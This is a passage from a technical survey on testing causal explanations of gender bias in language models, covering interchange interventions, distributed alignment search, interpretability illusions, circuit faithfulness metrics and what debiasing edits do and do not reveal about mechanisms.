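Existing studies have run interchange tests of gender using names, interchange tests of stereotypes using passages that state a pronoun, and ablations using conflicting cues. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have swapped a proposed gender value between two professions, checked that the swap left the profession unchanged, and tried the same swap on words like "man".

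### A protocol

The models, datasets and methods for such a study already exist. The thresholds below are suggestions, and choosing them before seeing the results matters most.

1. **Choose the sentences.** The 169 professions and 17 templates from Vig and colleagues would do for GPT-2. Keep pairs of professions whose logit differences are at least 2 apart, because a swap between similar professions can't test anything. Set aside 60 professions and five templates, and don't use them for any choice until the final test. Splitting by sentence isn't enough, since "nurse" would then occur on both sides.

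2. **Write down the predictions.** State A, B and C with their equations, the places assigned to their variables and the rule for combining "male" with "nurse". Estimate each word's value from unpatched sentences. Every prediction in the table then follows without further adjustment.

3. **Confirm the place.** Swap the whole vector at the chosen layer and position between two professions. Both the pronoun and a measure of the profession should change, for example the probability of "hospital" against "factory" in a continuation. If they don't, the information has already moved on or exists elsewhere too, and the later steps would be uninterpretable.

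4. **Learn the narrow swap.** Use DAS on pairs of training professions, starting with one direction and adding more only if the match on a separate set of training professions improves. Leave out "man", "woman" and names, since the later steps test whether the swap transfers to them.

5. **Run the discriminating swaps.** On the held-out professions and templates, swap between professions, swap with "male" or "female" in front of the noun, and swap between professions and words like "man" in both directions. Report the match, the IIA for tests where the specification predicts a different pronoun, and the separate probabilities of "she" and "he".

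6. **Run the controls.** Repeat everything with random directions, with a direction that DAS has learned from shuffled gender labels, and with arbitrary answers such as "dog" and "give". A random change should be as large as the real one. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of gender stereotypes in children's stories, makes this comparison by testing whether replaced activations have more effect than matched random changes.

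7. **Trace the route.** Use path patching to find which heads carry the value and whether it passes through "said". Then use causal scrubbing to check that the details the surviving specification ignores really don't matter.

Uncertainty estimates should use the profession as the unit, because 17 sentences about nurses are not 17 independent tests. *Once Upon a Bias* similarly resamples whole countries. It also applies a Holm correction across its four main tests, which reduces the chance that any of them passes by luck.

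Thresholds that depend on the results are less useful than thresholds set in advance. Chen and colleagues include a head in their retrieval circuits if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average. This rule is clear, but it can select a few heads even when every effect is tiny. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), which studies whether language models act on constraints they have recognised, uses a better rule. It required in advance that a patch move the log-probability gap by more than 1.0 where the constraint applied and by no more than 1.0 where it didn't, so a patch that moved the gap by more than 1.0 in both cases would fail.

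For gender, a specification could pass if its match on held-out professions is at least 0.7 and well above every control, and if the narrow swap changes the profession measure by less than a tenth as much as swapping the whole vector does. To decide between A and B, researchers would move the value of "nurse" into "The man said that". A predicts a shift of 4.55, and B predicts none. A shift below 1.5 would reject A, one above 3.0 would reject B, and anything in between would reject both as written. C would fail if the narrow swap changed the pronoun for new professions and left the professions recognisable. If none of the three passes, researchers should publish that result and test any revised specification on a new set of professions.

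## How a wrong account can pass the tests

A specification can correctly predict the results of an interchange test even if the network computes the pronoun in another way. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, mostly on tasks other than gendered pronouns. Two of the protocol's controls, held-out professions and random directions, don't detect all of them.

### Directions that matter only when patched

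Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping values along a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network with three internal values, which we can adapt to gender. Let *x* be +2 for "nurse" and −2 for "man". The internal vector is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

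$$d = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The first entry varies with gender but does not affect the output. The second would strongly affect the output, but it is zero for every word. All the gender information therefore reaches the output through the third entry.

Now suppose that distributed alignment search (DAS) proposes the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third entry altogether. The value along it is √2 for "nurse" and −√2 for "man". Swapping the value from "man" into "nurse" gives

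$$(2, 0, 2) - 2\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, -2, 2)$$

and the output becomes 2 × (−2) + 2 = −2, exactly as for "man". Swapping either of the first two entries alone would have no effect. Along the mixed direction, however, the gender difference in the first entry pushes the second to −2, a value that no word normally produces. Testing on new professions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because their first entries vary with gender too.

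Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found an example in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. They used DAS to find one direction in the neuron space of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space can't affect anything later. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, where a 100% reduction would make them equally likely on average.

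| What Makelov and colleagues swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, the unread part is the part that the three main name mover heads ignore.)

Swapping all the MLP's neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, so the MLP doesn't normally carry the signal that the DAS direction seemed to reveal. The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences, so overfitting to particular words doesn't explain the result. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect.

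The residual stream direction did much better. It also had a larger effect than the whole vector, as the DAS direction for pronouns did in CausalGym, so a direction shouldn't be dismissed just because its effect is modestly larger than the whole vector's.

In a study of gendered pronouns, a researcher might find a similar direction among the MLP neurons at "nurse" and report it as the gender value in specification A. The researcher could test this by repeating the swap without the unread part, checking whether the swap produces values that occur in ordinary sentences, or swapping the whole MLP output. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because all the information at a position has to pass through it.

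### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main technical objection is that removing the unread part of a correct direction can make it look wrong. In the toy network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1). Part of it counts as unread, because lowering the second entry by 1 while raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this remaining direction has 20% of the original effect.

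The same calculation leaves the mixed direction with 40% of its effect, so we would pick the wrong direction if we relied on this check. But the result depends on whether we rescale the remaining vector to length 1, which Wu and colleagues report the original code does. They expect rescaling to increase the loss of effect, but in this network it restores the full effect for both directions. The check therefore can't distinguish them here, which is a good reason to also swap the whole component.

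Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a percentage reduction in logit difference can be misleading when the model has almost no preference to begin with. Lowering a name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% roughly halves the logit difference but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial shift still matters, because several components often share a signal and three shifts of that size would change the answer. Partial shifts count for gender bias, because we want to explain the size of the preference as well as its direction. The protocol avoids tiny baselines by comparing professions whose logit differences are at least 2 apart.

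The two teams largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what the MLP direction means. Wu and colleagues reproduced the weak result in the MLP (4%) and found a strong one in the residual stream (70%). The MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the swap could change only one of them. In the toy network, this is mathematically equivalent to the illusion. Makelov and colleagues think such pairs are unlikely in real models, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need one. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about the network's geometry that interpretability methods should be able to find. On either view, the MLP as a whole does little on ordinary sentences, so a specification that assigned the gender value to it would be wrong about how the model normally chooses a pronoun.

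### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a variable lies along one or more directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A researcher could pass the activations through any reversible function, swap some of the resulting numbers, and then reverse the function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the function's complexity, such a map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The proof needs a few further assumptions:

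- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

Each sentence produces a different activation, so a complex enough function can treat each activation separately and make every swap give the required answer. Specifications A, B and C predict the same pronouns for sentences with one gendered word. With an unrestricted map, all three could therefore score 100% on swaps between such sentences in the same model, even though they disagree about what the swaps should do.

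Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice, using a version of the name task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible neural network as the map, they reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored close to 100% at every stage of training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

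Restricting the map makes the test meaningful again. The strictest option assigns variables to individual neurons, while DAS also allows directions in activation space. But a linear map can miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly. This is a concern for gender because a nonlinear classifier could still recover it from GloVe vectors after LEACE had erased the linear information. A failed search with DAS therefore doesn't show that the model has no gender value. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be.

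Another option is to require the map to work on new words. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the flexible map on different names, it had a low IIA on the new names. Holding out professions would have the same benefit, but it could also reject a correct map. If a model looks up each profession separately, as in C, a map that is correct for the training professions might fail on new ones.

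For gendered pronouns, another useful control would be to run the search on an untrained copy of the model. That copy has learned nothing, so any score the search achieves comes from the flexibility of the map. Researchers could also report scores for maps of several levels of complexity, to show how much the result depends on complexity.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can fit even without a learned map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this with networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

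The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly, and each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms passed with a perfect IIA, and there were 159 ways to assign them to the network.

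Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are vastly larger but also learn many more tasks, so we can't use these toy networks to estimate how many explanations would fit a gender bias.

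Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several can be equally small, and a difference of one neuron is a weak reason to prefer one algorithm over another. The paper suggests stricter criteria that would also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. It also considers the more pragmatic position that several explanations are acceptable if they make useful predictions. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model's pronouns, but we still wouldn't know whether the model uses A or B.

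Specifications A, B and C already pose this problem for gender, because all three fit sentences like "The nurse said that". When researchers run the tests for which the three make different predictions, they should search as hard for each rival specification as for the one they prefer.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

A circuit's faithfulness depends partly on how researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies, including Vig and colleagues' work on gender bias, and no two had made all the same choices. They then retested the GPT-2 circuit for the name task, whose original score was 87%:

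- Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. When they also kept the circuit's components only at the specified word positions, the median was well above 100%.
- Replacing activations with those from another sentence, instead of an average, generally gave lower scores.
- Ablating the same components at every word position also lowered the scores.

A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that weaken that preference. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an extreme example, a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would be a perfect match.

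A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 2.0 for "nurse" and 0.1 for another profession, while the circuit gives 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives a faithfulness of 95%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher score for the name circuit when they calculated the percentages first. Scores varied widely between sentences, with some in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many sentences where the circuit fails.

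The type of ablation also changes what the circuit has to do, because zero ablation removes information that similar sentences share, while patching from a similar sentence preserves it. Miller and colleagues showed this in tiny transformers built to run known programs. One connection carried only word positions, so it belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. Three search methods had appeared to make mistakes in these networks, but all three found the correct circuit once Miller and colleagues searched with the same type of ablation they used to define it.

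A circuit for the nurse sentence must include the components that predict a pronoun as the likely next word if the test uses zero ablation, but only those that distinguish the two professions if activations are replaced with those from "The engineer said that". A circuit could therefore score well because it predicts pronouns in general, even if it accounts for little of the bias. Researchers can detect this by repeating the test with several types of ablation and reporting the score for each sentence, along with the probabilities of "she" and "he".

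### Heads that compensate

A backup head can make an important head look unimportant in an ablation test, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the nurse sentence's logit difference of 1.98. When we remove it, a later head increases its contribution from 0.2 to 1.2. The logit difference falls by only 0.5, so the first head seems to account for about a quarter of the bias instead of three quarters. A wrong account in which gender reaches the pronoun mainly by another route would then pass the test.

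To check for this, we can remove the head while holding all later components at their original outputs. They can no longer compensate, so the logit difference falls by the full 1.5. But this also blocks any effect the head normally has through later layers, so it measures only the head's direct contribution. Removing the head together with its suspected backups is a useful second test.

### Circuits that aren't specific to a task

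A circuit may be important without being specific to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit made up of the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did the same for individual MLP neurons.

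| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit damaged a task almost as much as ablating its own. The neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but most of their neurons changed from example to example. A second search method, RelP, gave the same overall pattern, though it often chose different components. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

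For five of the six tasks, ablating the component circuit reduced accuracy clearly more than ablating a random set of the same size and type. With only this random control, these circuits would have looked like explanations of their tasks, even though much of what they contained was not specific to one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers.

None of the six tasks involves gender, but the result makes a missing baseline in Veloso and Schütze's comparison more important. They did not test circuits of the same size for unrelated tasks, such as addition or subject-verb agreement, on the gender prompts. If those circuits did nearly as well as the gender circuits, the transfer between factual and stereotypical circuits would be weak evidence for a shared gender mechanism.

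### One task, several circuits

Averaging over sentences can also combine different mechanisms into one circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which traces a circuit for a single prompt. For each head, ACC++ finds the signals from earlier components that make the head attend where it does. In a calculation based on one run of the model, it removes the most influential signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that produced those signals.

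Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to the name task, using both orders of the names and 15 different wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups according to the wording. The same head could also do its job with different information. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies the right name to the end of the sentence in both groups, but the signals that guide its attention point in partly opposite directions. When the right name comes second, other heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are less certain than the groupings.)

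A list of important heads would include head 9.9 in both cases and not show the difference. This may also help explain why Miller and colleagues found the standard GPT-2 circuit more faithful for one order of the names than for the other.

Franco and colleagues also traced circuits for gendered pronouns after names. In GPT-2 small, these circuits averaged 27 components and 28 connections, compared with 85 and 154 for the name task. The pronoun circuits may be missing earlier steps, because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to produce its signal, and early MLP layers seem to add much of the gender information at a profession word.

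If pronoun circuits vary in the same way, the model could use different signals for "The nurse said that" and "The nurse cried because", and one specification fitted to both might describe neither. Chandna and colleagues' nationality edges changed when they added two words to a prompt, which is another reason to check. Researchers could group the circuits by template, profession and direction of bias, then score the specification separately in each group. They could also learn a gender swap from one template and test it on another. If the swap worked only on the template it came from, the model would be using more than one mechanism, which the average score would not show.

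## What debiasing results show about the mechanism

Many papers that link gender bias to particular components don't test a specification. They find some components, alter them and check whether a bias score falls. The argument, often left implicit, has three steps:

1. A search finds components that affect biased predictions.
2. Altering those components lowers a bias score.
3. Therefore, those components compute the bias.

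*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, recommends the first two steps as a general way to improve language models. They may well be useful for that, but the third step doesn't follow, because many different changes to a network can lower the same score.

### Why a lower score doesn't identify the mechanism

Suppose we zero all the heads that carry information from "nurse" to "that" and the logit difference falls from +1.98 to about zero. Like the standard patch, this result can't distinguish specifications A, B and C, because in all three the information that favours "she" passes through those heads.

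Retraining a component gives even weaker evidence of what it did before. Suppose the early layers write a gender value that adds 1.98 to the logit difference, and fine-tuning changes a head that had no role in the bias so that it subtracts 1.98 after "nurse". The bias score drops to zero, but the early layers still write the same gender value.

Some bias scores can also fall when the model favours "she" over "he" as strongly as before. In the nurse sentence, "she" has a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a gap of 19.3 percentage points. If an intervention cuts both to a tenth by shifting probability to other words, the gap shrinks to 1.9 points. A score based on the gap would fall by 90%, although the logit difference would still be +1.98. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, most of the apparent debiasing came from a milder shift of this kind, towards neutral words like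 "they".

### Edits also work where the search found nothing

Two studies of other behaviours tested how much a successful edit reveals about where a model computes a behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, such as which city the Space Needle is in. For each fact, they added noise and then restored MLP outputs at different layers, the method that Cai and colleagues later used on gender. They then applied ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

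Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the effect of restoring a layer's outputs and how well ROME edits worked at that layer. If ROME worked by overwriting a stored fact, the edits should have worked best where restoration had the largest effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the restoration results raised this to only 94.8%.

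One reason is that the edits worked at nearly every layer tested. On average, ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Success therefore varied little between layers, leaving little for location to explain. A successful edit at one of these layers is also almost no evidence that the model stored the fact there.

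Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and used probes to select the 16 whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of each selected head made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random sets of 16 heads usually had no noticeable effect. This would usually count as good evidence that the selected heads are special.

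Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to make the answers as truthful as possible, still confined to 16 heads. Random heads now worked about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to training the attention output weights in every layer. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each worked about as well when edited alone, and none of the five had stood out in the probes.

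All later layers can read what a head writes, so training can often make the head write something that produces the desired behaviour. A successful edit therefore shows what a head can be made to do, which may be largely unrelated to what it did before. This objection applies less to ablation, because zeroing a head can't add a new signal.

The experiment also weakens a standard control, the comparison with random heads. Random heads did badly at first partly because the fixed vectors came from the same activation statistics that Wang and Veitch had used to select heads, which favoured the selected ones. The comparison is fair only if the edit suits both groups equally well. However, the experiment tested only one model and one broad behaviour, and a narrow behaviour such as choosing a pronoun may be harder to control from an arbitrary head.

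### Fine-tuning the selected components

To reduce gender bias in GPT-2 small, Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned only the heads they had found, using about 26,000 natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. They then measured how often the model gave the stereotypical version of a sentence a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. One of their tests was CrowS-Pairs, whose sentence pairs cover gender stereotypes beyond occupations.

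The table gives the percentage improvement over the original model, averaged over five training runs. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| What Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8* | 0.9 | 2.9* |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 3.5* | 1.4 | 1.9* |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
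| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2* | 3.2* |
| Full model | −1.4 | 4.6* | 2.3 |

(The heads from ACDC gave exactly the same figures as those from mediation analysis, so they add no separate evidence.)

On CrowS-Pairs, tuning the selected heads worked better than anything else tested. Tuning the heads chosen by DiffMask+ lowered the share of stereotypical choices from 58% to 55%, while tuning random heads had no effect. On WinoBias, tuning the selected heads worked no better than tuning random ones, and none of these changes was significant. If the ten heads computed gender bias in general, we'd expect tuning them to help on both tests. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets capture different forms of bias, which different components may produce.

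The results on the Professions dataset are more of a problem for the usual argument, because the searches used these sentences to find the heads. Tuning those heads reduced the share of stereotypical choices from 84% to only 81 or 82%, compared with 83% for random heads. The measure counts only which pronoun is more probable, so it wouldn't change if a preference weakened without reversing. The training data may also explain some of the weak effect. Balancing the total number of "he" and "she" doesn't guarantee that "he" refers to nurses as often as "she" does, so the tuning could have made "she" more likely everywhere and left the stereotypes in place.

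Prakash and Lee repeated the exercise on larger models, with about 18,000 sentences in which the gendered words had been swapped. They tuned either MLP layers 1 to 4, where they believed the bias began, or the attention heads that they believed copied it. These figures are the shares of Professions sentences on which each model preferred the stereotypical version:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
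|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Early MLP layers tuned | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Attention tuned | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Patching the early MLP layers reversed the pronouns in about three quarters of sentences in both LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. But tuning those layers greatly reduced the bias in Mistral-7B and barely changed it in LLaMA-3-8B. This is the only case where we can compare patching and editing on gender bias, and the patching result didn't predict whether an edit would work. Hase and colleagues found much the same for edits to facts.

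For attention, by contrast, tuning had more effect than patching. Patching the top 100 heads didn't reverse the pronouns in any sentence, while tuning attention in LLaMA-3-8B reversed the preference in about a third of the sentences. But the tuning seems to have covered far more than 100 heads. Prakash and Lee report training 1.7 billion attention parameters in LLaMA-2-7B, which is about as many as 25 of the model's 32 attention layers contain. In that model, 100 heads contain only about 0.2 billion.

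Scores on the other benchmarks were also mixed. Tuning the early MLP layers lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 0.65 to 0.51 in Mistral-7B but raised it from 0.63 to 0.65 in LLaMA-3-8B. Prakash and Lee treat the experiment as a way to build intuition, which seems right, especially because they didn't tune random components for comparison.

### Masking heads and corrupting edges

Removing a component is a more direct test than retraining it. In *Bias A-head?*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for biased heads in BERT using SEAT, a score that measures whether the model's vectors for words like "emotional" are closer to its vectors for female words or male ones. They calculated how SEAT would change if they weakened each head slightly, and found that 45 of the 144 heads increased the bias.

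Masking the top three heads lowered SEAT from 1.35 to 1.21, while masking three random heads gave 1.36. Masking all 45 heads also gave 1.21, but damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text far more. Masking the other 42 heads therefore didn't lower SEAT any further, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each head contributes its own share of the bias.

Yang and colleagues had chosen the heads using SEAT, so they repeated the experiment with a second measure based on BERT's word predictions. The effect of masking depended on the type of bias and the number of heads masked. Masking the top ten heads reduced the bias linking men with mathematics and women with the arts from 1.23 to 0.86, but the bias linking men with careers and women with family stayed at 1.39. Masking all 45 heads raised the career bias to 1.57.

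Chandna and colleagues corrupted their top-ranked edges using "broadcaster" as the replacement profession. They also measured how this affected two unrelated tasks: judging whether sentences are grammatical and finding names in text. The ranges cover their two gender templates.

| | Change in gender bias | Change in grammar task | Change in name task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, top 400 edges | −20 to −22% | −1 to −3% | −3% |
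| GPT-2 Large, top 1,000 edges | −1 to −3% | −6 to −10% | 0 to −1% |
| Llama-2, top 3,000 edges | −25 to −29% | −6 to −7% | −4 to −6% |

The results for GPT-2 small and Llama-2 are fairly encouraging. In Llama-2, corrupting about 0.2% of the edges removed more than a quarter of the measured bias. But in GPT-2 Large, the supposed bias edges mattered more for grammar than for bias.

Even successful debiasing doesn't show what information the edges carry. If they carried the profession's identity and later layers looked up its pronoun, as in C, replacing "doctor" with "broadcaster" along those edges would reduce the bias just as well.

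### Removing part of a head's output

An attention head often has several functions, so zeroing a whole head is likely to damage other abilities. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, July 2026) proposed a more selective method called ROBIN. It swaps "he" and "she" in WinoBias sentences and finds the four directions along which a head's output changes most. It then removes those directions from the head's output and leaves the other 60 or so unchanged.

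Jahan applied ROBIN to 20 heads in each of four small models. The WinoBias gap is the average difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points. Perplexity is measured on ordinary text. Lower is better for both measures.

| | WinoBias gap, original | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, ROBIN | Perplexity, whole heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.0 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
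| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 96.3 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 135.3 | 311.9 |

ROBIN clearly does less damage than zeroing whole heads, and it greatly reduces the gap. But the gap can also shrink because both pronouns become less likely. Perplexity would hardly reveal this, because gendered pronouns make up only a small part of ordinary text. Reporting the logit difference, or the two probabilities separately, would show whether this explains the reduction.

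The way ROBIN selects heads makes this concern more serious. It ranks them by how sensitive the model's pronoun prediction is to their attention weights, averaged over the "he" and "she" versions, so a head that makes both pronouns equally more likely would rank highly. The removed directions separate "he" from "she", which is a difference in factual gender, and Jahan doesn't test whether the edited models still predict "she" after "woman".

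Jahan also notes using the same WinoBias data to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result. The only separate check on bias was StereoSet, which covers race, religion and professions as well as gender. On StereoSet, where a score of 50 means no preference for stereotypes, all four models moved slightly further from 50, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Jahan describes the heads as candidate locations and doesn't present ROBIN as a causal explanation.

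### Biased heads that go quiet

Chain-of-thought prompting leaves the network unchanged and asks the model to reason in writing before it answers. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reduces gender bias in five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one and "unknown", which was always correct. The effect was inconsistent. The prompting raised Mistral-7B's share of "unknown" answers from 64% to 95% on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, but lowered the share for QwQ, a model trained to reason, from 85% to 68% on SocioEconomicQA.

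Pearman and colleagues then examined three Qwen-family models, including QwQ. When a model chose the stereotypical answer, certain clusters of attention heads attended more to the stereotypical words. When it chose "unknown", the same heads divided their attention about evenly. Chain-of-thought prompting made attention more balanced overall. Yet probes trained on the models' hidden states could usually predict which type of answer the model would give, even in layers whose heads showed little bias. They conclude that the heads are only "momentarily quiet" and that the bias remains encoded in the model.

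The attention results give us reason not to assume that a head with low activity has been debiased. The probes are weaker evidence that bias persisted, because they predicted the model's choice among the three types of answer. The model computes this choice from its hidden states, so we'd expect a probe to be able to predict it from them. Even if a model had stopped using stereotypes and answered "unknown", a probe could still predict that answer from its hidden states. A better probe would test whether the stereotype can be decoded when the model answers "unknown". An intervention would test whether the stereotype still affects the answer.

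Pearman and colleagues also didn't alter the heads, so they can't tell whether balanced attention causes the "unknown" answers or just accompanies them. They acknowledge that the causal role of attention is disputed and that data leakage may have inflated the probes' scores.

### How much of the mechanism these studies test

The table compares what each study established about the mechanism. An intervention can refute an account of the mechanism only if the account predicts a result that might not occur.

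| | Names components | States an algorithm | Runs an intervention that could refute it | Checks new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chintam and colleagues | Yes, heads | No | No, only compares selected and random heads | Yes, with mixed results |
| Chandna and colleagues | Yes, edges | No | No | Only for side effects on other tasks |
| Prakash and Lee | Yes, layers and heads | Partly, as a sequence of features | Partly, by patching each step | Yes, with mixed results |
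| Yang and colleagues | Yes, heads | No | No, but tests a prediction about attention | Yes, with a second measure and text from Reddit |
| Jahan | Yes, heads | No | No | Yes, on StereoSet, without improvement |
| Pearman and colleagues | Yes, clusters of heads | No | No, only observes them | Yes for answers, but its main attention results use one dataset |

All six studies identify components, but only Prakash and Lee come close to stating an algorithm. They patched each step of the three-step account, and one prediction failed because patching the top 100 heads reversed no sentences. Their remaining claim, that copying is spread over many heads, is weaker than the one they set out to test. Their account also has no numbers and no rule for conflicting cues, so we can't use it to distinguish A from B.

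Yang and colleagues tested a falsifiable prediction without altering the heads. They predicted that a biased head would attend more strongly from "emotional" to "women" in "women are emotional" than to "men" in "men are emotional". In 500 sentences from a Reddit forum, the heads they had labelled as biased did attend more to the gendered word in the stereotypical version, and the other heads showed no significant difference. This supports their selection of heads, but it doesn't show what the heads copy or how that affects BERT's output.

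The debiasing experiment with observable propagation is another partial exception. It started from a computed direction and implied a specific change in output, but most of that change didn't occur. Trinley and colleagues stated three algorithms and tested them with interchange interventions, but only on passages that already contained a pronoun. Debiasing results therefore mainly show where an intervention can have an effect, and hardly test the mechanism by which a model gets from "nurse" to "she".

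### Why so few studies test an algorithm

Bias benchmarks measure outcomes, so a method that lowers a bias score without much damage to the model can be published regardless of why it works. Editing has also become a common way to check claims about where a network stores or computes something. Hase and colleagues cite 14 earlier papers that validated such claims by editing the suggested place. They point out that these experiments don't show whether the same change was possible elsewhere in the network.

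Testing an algorithm with the protocol for A, B and C also takes far more work than running a benchmark before and after an edit. And proposing an algorithm is riskier for the researcher than listing important heads, because a list yields few predictions that an experiment could contradict.

### When the mechanism matters

A developer who only wants a less biased model could argue that it doesn't much matter which heads are responsible, as long as the model treats nurses and engineers fairly in careful tests. Several of these results support this view. Hase and colleagues found that the best way to choose a layer for editing facts was to ignore where the facts seemed to be and use a layer that generally works well. Chintam and colleagues improved WinoBias results more by tuning the whole model than by tuning the selected heads, although tuning the whole model raised perplexity from 23.7 to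 34.2, compared with about 28 for the heads.

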